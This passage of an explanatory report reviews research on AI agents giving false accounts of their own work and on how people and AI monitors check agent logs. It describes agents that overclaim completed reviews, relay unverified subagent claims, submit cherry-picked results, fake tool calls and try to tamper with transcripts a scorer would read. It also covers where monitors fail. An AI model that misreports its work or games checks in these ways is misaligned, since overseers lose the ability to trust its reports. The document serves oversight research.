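Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few very long cases raised these averages; the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool calls, but not the time users spent finding the error or thinking and typing between responses. It also includes some time spent finishing work that the agent should have done anyway. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these exchanges, compared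 with 18 percent in other sessions.

### What users complain about

Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled in an earlier study of 20,574 real coding sessions. Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they defined as a problem that the developer raised during the session. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of these episodes, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, and Yang and colleagues add that the share has increased over time. The share would also rise if other problems became rarer, so agents may not be misreporting more often. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that most of the episodes created extra work for developers and reduced their trust rather than causing damage.

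Users describe similar problems outside the coding session. *Babysitting AI Agents* used a model to identify 6,623 descriptions of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026. In 10.3 percent of these descriptions, the agent had given a false account of its own actions. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4 percent) or ignored instructions (13 percent).

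These percentages are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures those users had encountered most often were not the ones people posted about most. Complaints might understate how common false reports are, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, and the survey participants rated false reports as relatively serious but hard to notice.

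### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent's report contains a number that its work doesn't support, the agent usually didn't make the number up. They studied a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write a research paper for each of fifteen open problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity.

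The researchers hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The others had no source in the files, though an agent may have calculated some without saving the result. The four-in-five figure is rough because it comes from only 18 papers from a single benchmark.

A checker who only searched the agent's files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. If an agent at the shop reports a $64 refund for the coffee grinder, but the $64 payment in the ledger was for somebody else's kettle, an employee who searches only for the amount will find it and approve the claim. To catch the error, she also has to match the order number.

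### What developers disclose

Developers have begun to report the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If other models do this too, that would help explain why agents with subagents so rarely admitted a gap, because the main agent may not know which files its subagents skipped.

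After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, and OpenAI's own card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished.

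### Why 80, 37 and 9 percent can all be right

The headline figures seem to disagree wildly, but each is a share of something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | Reports that falsely claimed a complete review or kept silent about the gap | 774 test runs in which the agent left a file unread | *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* |
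| 37.24% | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports from real coding sessions | Yang and colleagues |
| 9.4% | Actions that the final message mentions | All logged actions in a session, averaged over 5,115 sessions | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |

All three could be true of the refund shop at the same time. Suppose the agents process 1,000 refunds and fail to send the confirmation email in 100 of them. In 80 of those 100 incomplete runs, or 80 percent, the agent reports that it sent the email. Of all 1,000 reports, 370, or 37 percent, contain at least one false or unsupported statement, including those 80. If each run has 22 actions and the final message mentions two, the messages cover 9 percent of the actions.

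The 9 percent measures how complete the reports are, not how often they are wrong. The 80 percent covers only runs in which the agent didn't finish the reading. Across all 1,140 runs, agents misled in 54.6 percent. That figure is more comparable to the 37 percent, but the tasks and definitions still differ. OverclaimBench checks only what an agent says about the scope of its review, while Yang and colleagues check every claim about the work and don't count omissions.

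The studies of real work also overlap, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Yang and colleagues used the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and took some cases from Tang and colleagues. All three studies are about coding, and nobody has yet published a comparable figure for work such as handling refunds.

### Errors and lies

Researchers have good evidence of omissions, unsupported claims and overclaims in agents' reports. None of these studies shows that agents intend to deceive, and OverclaimBench uses a definition that doesn't depend on intent.

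A language model that opens one proof and reports having read 240 may be lying, but there are other possible explanations. It may write that it read everything because reviews usually end that way, or because training rewarded reports that sounded complete. OverclaimBench also gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to approve the document. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that every step was justified. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, though the paper offers this only as an interpretation.

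Other cases come closer to deliberate deception. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a benchmark in which agents ran many near-identical experiments and submitted the best result. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. In the Hugging Face break-in, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with them.

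The shop can check a refund without knowing whether an agent misreports deliberately, but the answer affects how far it can trust its tests. An agent that misreports by mistake will probably make similar mistakes in tests and in real work, but one that does so deliberately may misreport less when it expects a check. In that case, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the rates measured in OverclaimBench would be a lower bound.

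## Do people catch an agent's errors from what they are shown?

A false self-report does little harm if the overseer notices that it is false. In recent experiments, though, people reviewing an agent's work missed roughly half of its errors, even with several minutes per task. A redesigned display seems to have made reviewers faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate.

### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

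*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent works in a web browser while a person supervises. Its display shows the agent's plan, summaries of groups of actions, and a description of each action, alongside screenshots and, during the run, a live view of the browser.

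In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

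Most of the mistakes were small steps that changed the answer. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two participants noticed, one of whom happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant read that the agent had added three items and believed it, though the browser's cart held two.

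Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several read little beyond the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### A reasonable-looking process

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct:

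| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written account, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

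The percentages of wrong answers caught correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six answers. Each design also had its own tasks, and some designs may have had easier tasks than others.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the coffee-grinder refund would show the agent looking up the order, checking the customer's identity, refunding her and emailing her. Those steps are sensible, and the chart would look much the same even if the email never went out.

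### Faster, surer and no more accurate

The third study tested a new display built around the specification. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

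| | Old display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The intervals are wide. The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers barely excludes zero.

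Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, because participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of errors with both displays, 13 of the 24 wrong answers.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, as if someone had checked it. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

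### Why confidence is a poor measure

Asking staff how sure they feel with each display could mislead an operator choosing between them. Participants in the third study felt surer with the new display, but their confidence with it gave no warning of mistakes. It averaged 4.71 when they accepted a correct answer and 4.82 when they accepted a wrong one. With the old display, the averages were 5.05 and 3.64, so a low rating gave some warning. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, but a larger experiment points the same way.

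In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

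Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it.

People's behavior was a better indicator of whether they had caught the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed it (62 percent, against 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An operator that measures diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate reviewers who miss defects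 as more diligent than those who catch them.

Knowing the subject helped too. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The refund shop should probably choose reviewers who know refunds well over its most enthusiastic AI users.

Alertness after a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop fits what participants described in an earlier round of interviews, where one said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

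### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The participant who believed in the third item in the pizza cart is an example, since the evidence against it was in the browser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists automation bias with two related problems. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Complacency makes them monitor less closely when the system usually works.

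Accepting an answer unchecked isn't always a bias. If an agent is right 98 times in 100 and a mistake costs a dollar, an overseer who checks everything is wasting her time. She goes wrong when she also accepts unchecked answers on tasks that the agent handles less reliably, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See described.

### What developers check and what they skip

In laboratory studies, people review an agent's work because the experimenter asks them to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents at work. Much of this oversight happens before the agent starts. Developers forbid certain actions, draft a plan with the agent, and break the job into small pieces that they can test separately.

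Developers rarely watch the agent while it works. The researchers suggest this is because small tasks finish quickly and a glance seems enough. They notice trouble indirectly, for example when a run takes unusually long. Some developers also said that correcting an agent halfway through seldom works, so they stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most checking happens afterwards, and developers described four shortcuts:

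| Shortcut | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the plan | Reads the plan and assumes that the agent followed it | The agent departs from the plan |
| Trust the tests | Treats passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the defect, as in the silent-defect experiment |
| Spot-check | Skims the names of functions, the list of changed files or the agent's summary | The error is in a part that looks ordinary |
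| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepts code in a language or library that the developer doesn't know | Nobody involved can recognise the error |

The first shortcut is especially risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final messages tend to resemble the plan most in the sessions where the agents departed from it furthest, so a developer who compares the two may find a perfect match even when the agent didn't follow the plan.

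The developers had practical reasons for these shortcuts. Agents produce a lot of code, and people read code more slowly when they didn't write it. When an agent fixes one problem, it may also change something elsewhere, so the developer has to review everything again. Some developers still did this, including one whose code had to fit into a larger system and who read and approved every line. Another let the agent "run wild", but only on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

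Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how many errors developers miss by taking them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who supervise longer runs may watch more, or even less because there is more to check.

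### Better displays or better jobs?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any display can fix this, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the system fails. If agents handle every ordinary refund, the shop's staff will slowly forget how to judge a difficult one.

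Their remedies therefore change the reviewer's job as well as what appears on the screen. Reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the agent's, answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate staff, and stop rewarding people for the number of approvals. The paper reviews decades of automation research to argue for a position, and it includes no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites for declining skills is early or self-reported, and nobody has tested the remedies together on people who oversee agents.

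In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) put more weight on authority and resources. Like Gaube and colleagues, they argue that a person can't intervene effectively without information and control. If she has only a pause button, she takes the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. They want operators to name who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and to give those people time, training and access to the logs. They also ask the companies that build agents to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it.

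Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents. In one case, an agent had to compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group, and by luck the result fell within the permitted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The case is another reason to read logs, but it is little evidence of whether more time or authority would help an ordinary employee.

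Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the position paper and the Data & Society report, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent teams would be.

The experiments partly support both sides. Time is clearly a constraint, since participants using the redesigned display took an average of 221 seconds per judgement, and the refund shop already couldn't spare three minutes per log. But time and authority aren't enough. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment could inspect, test and rewrite the code, and they decided when to move on, yet they missed most of the silent defects.

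People do seem to catch failures when the design makes them visible, since the same programmers readily spotted the defects that the checks exposed. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for dark patterns when supervising an agent. Dark patterns are web designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as accepting hidden terms. However, participants followed the agent's path and gave less attention to the rest of the page. The usual split screen, with the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other, also divided their attention.

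Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary and dispute only that they are sufficient. The sensible course for the refund shop is to improve the display, give reviewers fewer and better-chosen runs, and measure whether they catch more errors.

### What the display should put first

**The display should show the agent's assumptions.** In the aquarium task, the answer depended on an estimated price and an assumed place of residence, which most participants missed among the listed steps. When later designs listed assumptions separately, participants praised the list and some used it to find errors. The refund agent's display, for instance, should show that the agent took the customer's word that the grinder was broken.

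**The display should mark claims that have no evidence behind them.** The green ticks in the redesigned display came from the agent's account, so they could make a false claim look verified. A claim should get a tick only if a record other than the agent's statement supports it. Participants also wanted the display to distinguish information that the agent couldn't find from information that contradicted the answer.

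**Put exceptions first.** Participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Visible failures drew their attention to the right place. A display in this order would show the grinder refund as follows:

| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Failed | The email tool timed out; the agent reported "sent" |
| Grinder arrived broken | Assumed | The customer's message; no photograph |
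| $64 paid for the right order | Confirmed | Payment ledger |
| Customer's identity | Confirmed | Result of the identity check |

The last of these rules can make a run look safe when it isn't, because the software found no exceptions, just as code with a silent defect looked safe once it had passed the checks. Reviewers therefore still need to see some unflagged runs, as they do when they sample logs.

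None of the studies tested these three rules separately. They are reasonable inferences from the errors people made, and the shop should test whether they work before relying on them.

### Testing a display with planted errors

To test a display, the shop can copy finished runs, put a known error into some of the copies, and mix them into the reviewers' queue. One copy might show the right amount paid on the wrong order, and another might show an email that never went out. No customer's money is at stake, because the runs are copies. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and recommend them as direct evidence of whether a reviewer is still paying attention.

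The shop should assign the old and new displays at random and use the same mix of errors with both. Some errors are much harder to see than others, so a display tested on easy errors would look better than it is. In the silent-defect experiment, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

The shop should also scatter planted errors among ordinary runs. If people are most alert just after a visible failure, staff will catch more errors when they are planted close together than they normally would.

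A test with planted errors also has to count the correct runs that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error but makes customers wait for their money.

Small tests will mislead. In June the shop's managers caught 9 of 20 planted errors, or 45 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 26 to 66. Suppose a new display would raise the true rate from 45 to 65 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the number of planted errors needed with each display is roughly

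n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.45)² ≈ 93.

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, so the shop needs more than 93 judgements if a few reviewers make them all. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers for each display and could easily have missed an improvement of this size.

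Planted errors may also train people. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the next three. Practice may explain some of the rise. Their confidence hardly changed, so they improved without becoming better judges of when they had failed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when someone misses a canary (a planted error), the response should be a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. Staff who fear for their jobs will learn to look for the planted errors rather than the real ones. The shop can reduce that risk by reporting results by display and shift rather than by person.

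## Can another AI model read the logs and report on the agent?

People miss about half of an agent's errors even with several minutes per task, and the shop's overseer has 11.5 seconds per run. Another AI model could read all 50,000 logs, but its reports may be wrong too. In one recent study, a model found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. In another, the researchers drew no conclusions from a model's verdicts because it approved too many claims that a person had rejected.

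### From a log to a report

A monitor can check self-reports in five steps. For the coffee-grinder refund, they would look like this:

| Step | Coffee-grinder run |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the self-report into claims | "Identity verified", "$64 refunded", "confirmation sent" |
| 2. Find the log entries that bear on each claim | The identity check, the payment call, the email call |
| 3. Judge whether the entries support the claim | They support the first two claims; the time-out contradicts "confirmation sent" |
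| 4. Group the findings from many runs | The monitor finds the same false claim in 211 other runs |
| 5. Write the summary | "In 212 of 50,000 runs, the agent reported an email after the email tool had timed out", with a link to each run |

Ordinary software can check some of a report's claims against the log. In their study of coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich settled 45 percent of claims with fixed rules. If a report said that the agent had edited a file, a rule searched the log for the file's name. If it said that the agent had left the file alone, the rule checked that no logged action touched it.

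Claims about results are harder to check, because the monitor has to find the action that established the result. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the text of the test files but never ran them.

Checking each claim in a self-report can't reveal what the report omits. If the refund agent had written only "$64 refunded", that claim would have passed. The monitor also has to list the errors and irreversible actions in the log and check whether the self-report mentions them.

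### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, combines database queries with language models. The user asks a coding agent a question, and the agent writes a script to answer it. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query picks 100 logs, and a small model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each. Another query gathers these notes, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories. The user can approve each model step before it runs and can require the model to cite the passages it based its answers on.

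3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes how Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transluce traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49 percent of the newer model's runs and 29 percent of the older one's. This finding is easy to trust because anyone can count time-outs without a model.

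The UK's AI Security Institute uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. Its users write "scanners", which search every log for fixed words or ask a language model a question about each log. Dubois and colleagues used it to find out why models had scored unexpectedly low on hacking tests. Some had refused to do the tasks, but a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, this model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the log, so they clarified its instructions.

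CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, also used AI models to check its test logs for cheating because it had too many to read by hand.

Accuracy depends on the question, the instructions and the model, so users of either tool have to measure it for each new question. Both tools let them do this by comparing the model's answers with human labels.

### FaithDetector

The 87 percent figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives an agent's report, along with the earlier conversation and tool records. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on four categories into which the researchers had sorted false claims.

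For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They ran both methods on 419 real reports and scored them on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
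| Flags that were correct (precision) | 421 of 463 (91%) | 289 of 367 (79%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06 | 80.42 |

F1 combines precision and recall. FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91 for unfaithful claims and 97.21 for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so it gives unfaithful claims as much weight as faithful ones, even though they are rarer. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct on about 79 percent of these claims, because that share is faithful, but its macro-F1 would be only 44.

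The gain over the plain request was 12.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.7 to 15.5. One report claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim, which the plain request missed.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the taxonomy. FaithDetector also had a set procedure and answer format, whereas the plain request left the model free to mention a few problems and stop. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the taxonomy's effect, which they could measure by running FaithDetector's procedure without the taxonomy.

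FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it was too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The human labellers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the installation had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because nothing in the log confirmed that the file existed afterwards. A monitor that strict could also reject a report of "$64 refunded" because nobody had checked the customer's bank account.

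### The lenient judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims that their matching rules couldn't settle. To test the model, they coded 99 of these claims by hand, without looking at its verdicts, for whether any action in the log supported the claim.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

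They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56 percent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge approved 67 percent of the claims and the hand coder 36 percent. If each had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on

0.67 × 0.36 + 0.33 × 0.64 = 45 percent of claims.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

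κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185.

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers chose the sample to cover each kind of verdict the judge had given, so the 67 percent doesn't measure how often the judge approves claims in general. The error rates within each kind of verdict are better evidence of leniency. The hand coder rejected 37 of the judge's 66 approvals (56 percent) but overturned only 7 of its 33 rejections (21 percent).

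### Why the two results differ

The published figures are enough to calculate both measures for all three methods:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 93 | 0.86 |
| Same model, plain request | 80 | 0.61 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | 56 | 0.19 |

Differences in instructions probably don't explain most of the gap, because GPT-6 Astra did much better than the lenient judge even with a one-sentence request. The choice of model may matter more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't name the model they used as a judge, but they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, for other steps.

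The claims also differed in difficulty. Fixed rules had already removed the easy ones before the hand coder judged the remaining 99, and the coder had to answer yes or no for each. When the researchers had earlier allowed "partial" as an answer, 77 percent of the judgements were "partial". Yang and colleagues, by contrast, left out claims that the records couldn't settle. FaithDetector would probably score below 93 on the 99 claims.

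Access to the log may also have mattered. FaithDetector could read everything that preceded the report, while the lenient judge received only a list of candidate actions. If that list left out the actions' results, the judge couldn't have told a passed test from a failed one. This can't fully explain the leniency, since the hand coder worked from the same material, but missing evidence makes it easier for a lenient judge to accept a claim.

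The labels in both studies have weaknesses. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would raise the detector's score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare their judge with a single set of hand codes, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed. Running both judges on the same claims, with labels from several people, would settle the matter.

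### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A model that can explain why a run failed may still be poor at stopping one that is failing. *ReplayRCA* tests both abilities in a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and answer customers.

In the after-the-fact test, a model reads the log of a failed run, picks a step and proposes one different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then five more with the agent's original action, because agents sometimes recover on a second try. The score is

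repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51 percentage points on 62 failures, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent him an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a new email. Seven of the new emails worked all five times, while the original worked once in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount instead. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with the original amount.

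In the live test, the model has no access to the run's outcome and can replace only one action, just before an irreversible step.

| Supervisor | Repair after the fact | Repair live | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
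| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run but often didn't save it. GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live than after the fact, the only significant difference among the four models tested both ways. It often intervened early, and in 81 percent of cases it made the agent read something, such as an order. The agent could still make the same mistake later.

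An operator should therefore test a live supervisor on live runs. The operator may not need the most expensive model, since there was no statistically significant difference between the top model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote about 8,700 tokens at each check, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A run had 17 possible checks on average.

These results come from one simulated shop and from failures by small models. Most of the test runs were heading for failure. In a real shop, where most runs go well, a supervisor that interrupts 3 good runs in 25 would interrupt thousands of good runs a month.

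### What misleads a model judge

**Related models may make the same mistakes.** If the refund agent mistakes a time-out for a success, a monitor built on the same model may do so too. Dubois and colleagues cite studies in which model judges favoured longer answers, and others in which they favoured their own answers or those of similar models. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list the second bias among their study's limitations, because they used a Claude model to read reports mostly from Claude agents.

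A second monitor helps less if it misses the same false claims as the first. Suppose each monitor misses 13 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, only 1.7 percent of false claims get past both, but if they miss exactly the same claims, the full 13 percent do.

*ReplayRCA* gives some reason not to overstate the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two best live supervisors even though it had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. A model can evidently correct some of its own mistakes when assigned to look for them.

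**Confident wording can win approval.** Yang and colleagues cite a workshop study in which model judges relied on signs of completion, such as a confident closing statement. Judges vary, though. In another test the paper cites, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons. Splitting a self-report into separate claims may help, because the judge then sees a claim such as "confirmation sent" without the confident wording around it.

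**Leading questions can produce false findings.** Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two runs will probably name a difference even if there isn't a valid one. The shop should have the model measure the same thing in every run, such as the number of failed tool calls, and compare the numbers afterwards.

**Summaries of summaries can pass on errors.** For long logs, Transluce recommends summarising each one and then grouping the summaries. This saves reading, but the model grouping them never sees the logs. If the first summary of the grinder run wrongly lists the customer as having received an email, the final report will include her among the customers who received one. Each finding should keep its link to the original log entry at every stage.

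Logs also contain text from customers, websites and the agent itself, and any of it may influence the model that reads them.

### Checking the monitor

The shop can measure a monitor's errors by having people label a sample of the same runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing the sample from every category the monitor uses, including the runs it didn't flag. The labellers shouldn't see the monitor's verdicts. One careful person is enough to check whether a payment matches an order, but several should judge whether an email was rude, because people disagree about rudeness.

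The monitor's error rates belong in the monthly report beside its findings, because the reader needs them to interpret the counts. Let s be the share of self-reports that the monitor flags, r the share of false reports it flags, and f the share of accurate reports it wrongly flags. The true share of false reports is then

p = (s − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the monitor flags 3,000 of 50,000 self-reports, or 6 percent, and r and f are estimated from labelled samples at 87 percent and 2 percent. Then p is 0.04 / 0.85, or 4.7 percent, so about 2,350 reports are false rather than 3,000. If f were 3 percent, the estimate would fall to about 1,790. The shop therefore has to label enough accurate reports to measure f well.

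These rates apply only to the model and instructions that the shop tested. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation whenever the model changes. The shop should probably do the same when it changes the refund agent, since a new agent may make different mistakes.

Every finding should also quote the log entry behind it. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes report findings that are clearly not in the log, and that requiring them to cite the passage reduces this. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted entry exists, but a person still has to check a sample to see whether the entries support the findings. For example, a quoted $64 payment may be real but for another customer's kettle.

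Quotations can't correct a faulty log, such as one that records "ok" for an email that never left the queue.

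## What records are needed to check a claim about an agent?

The shop can catch errors in the log itself only by comparing it with a record that neither the agent nor its harness writes, such as the mail gateway's delivery log.

Operators also make claims, and these can cover thousands of runs. The shop might tell its bank that "a manager approves every refund above $100". Before anyone can check this, the shop has to say exactly what the claim means and which records would show whether it is true.

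### Four things to fix in advance

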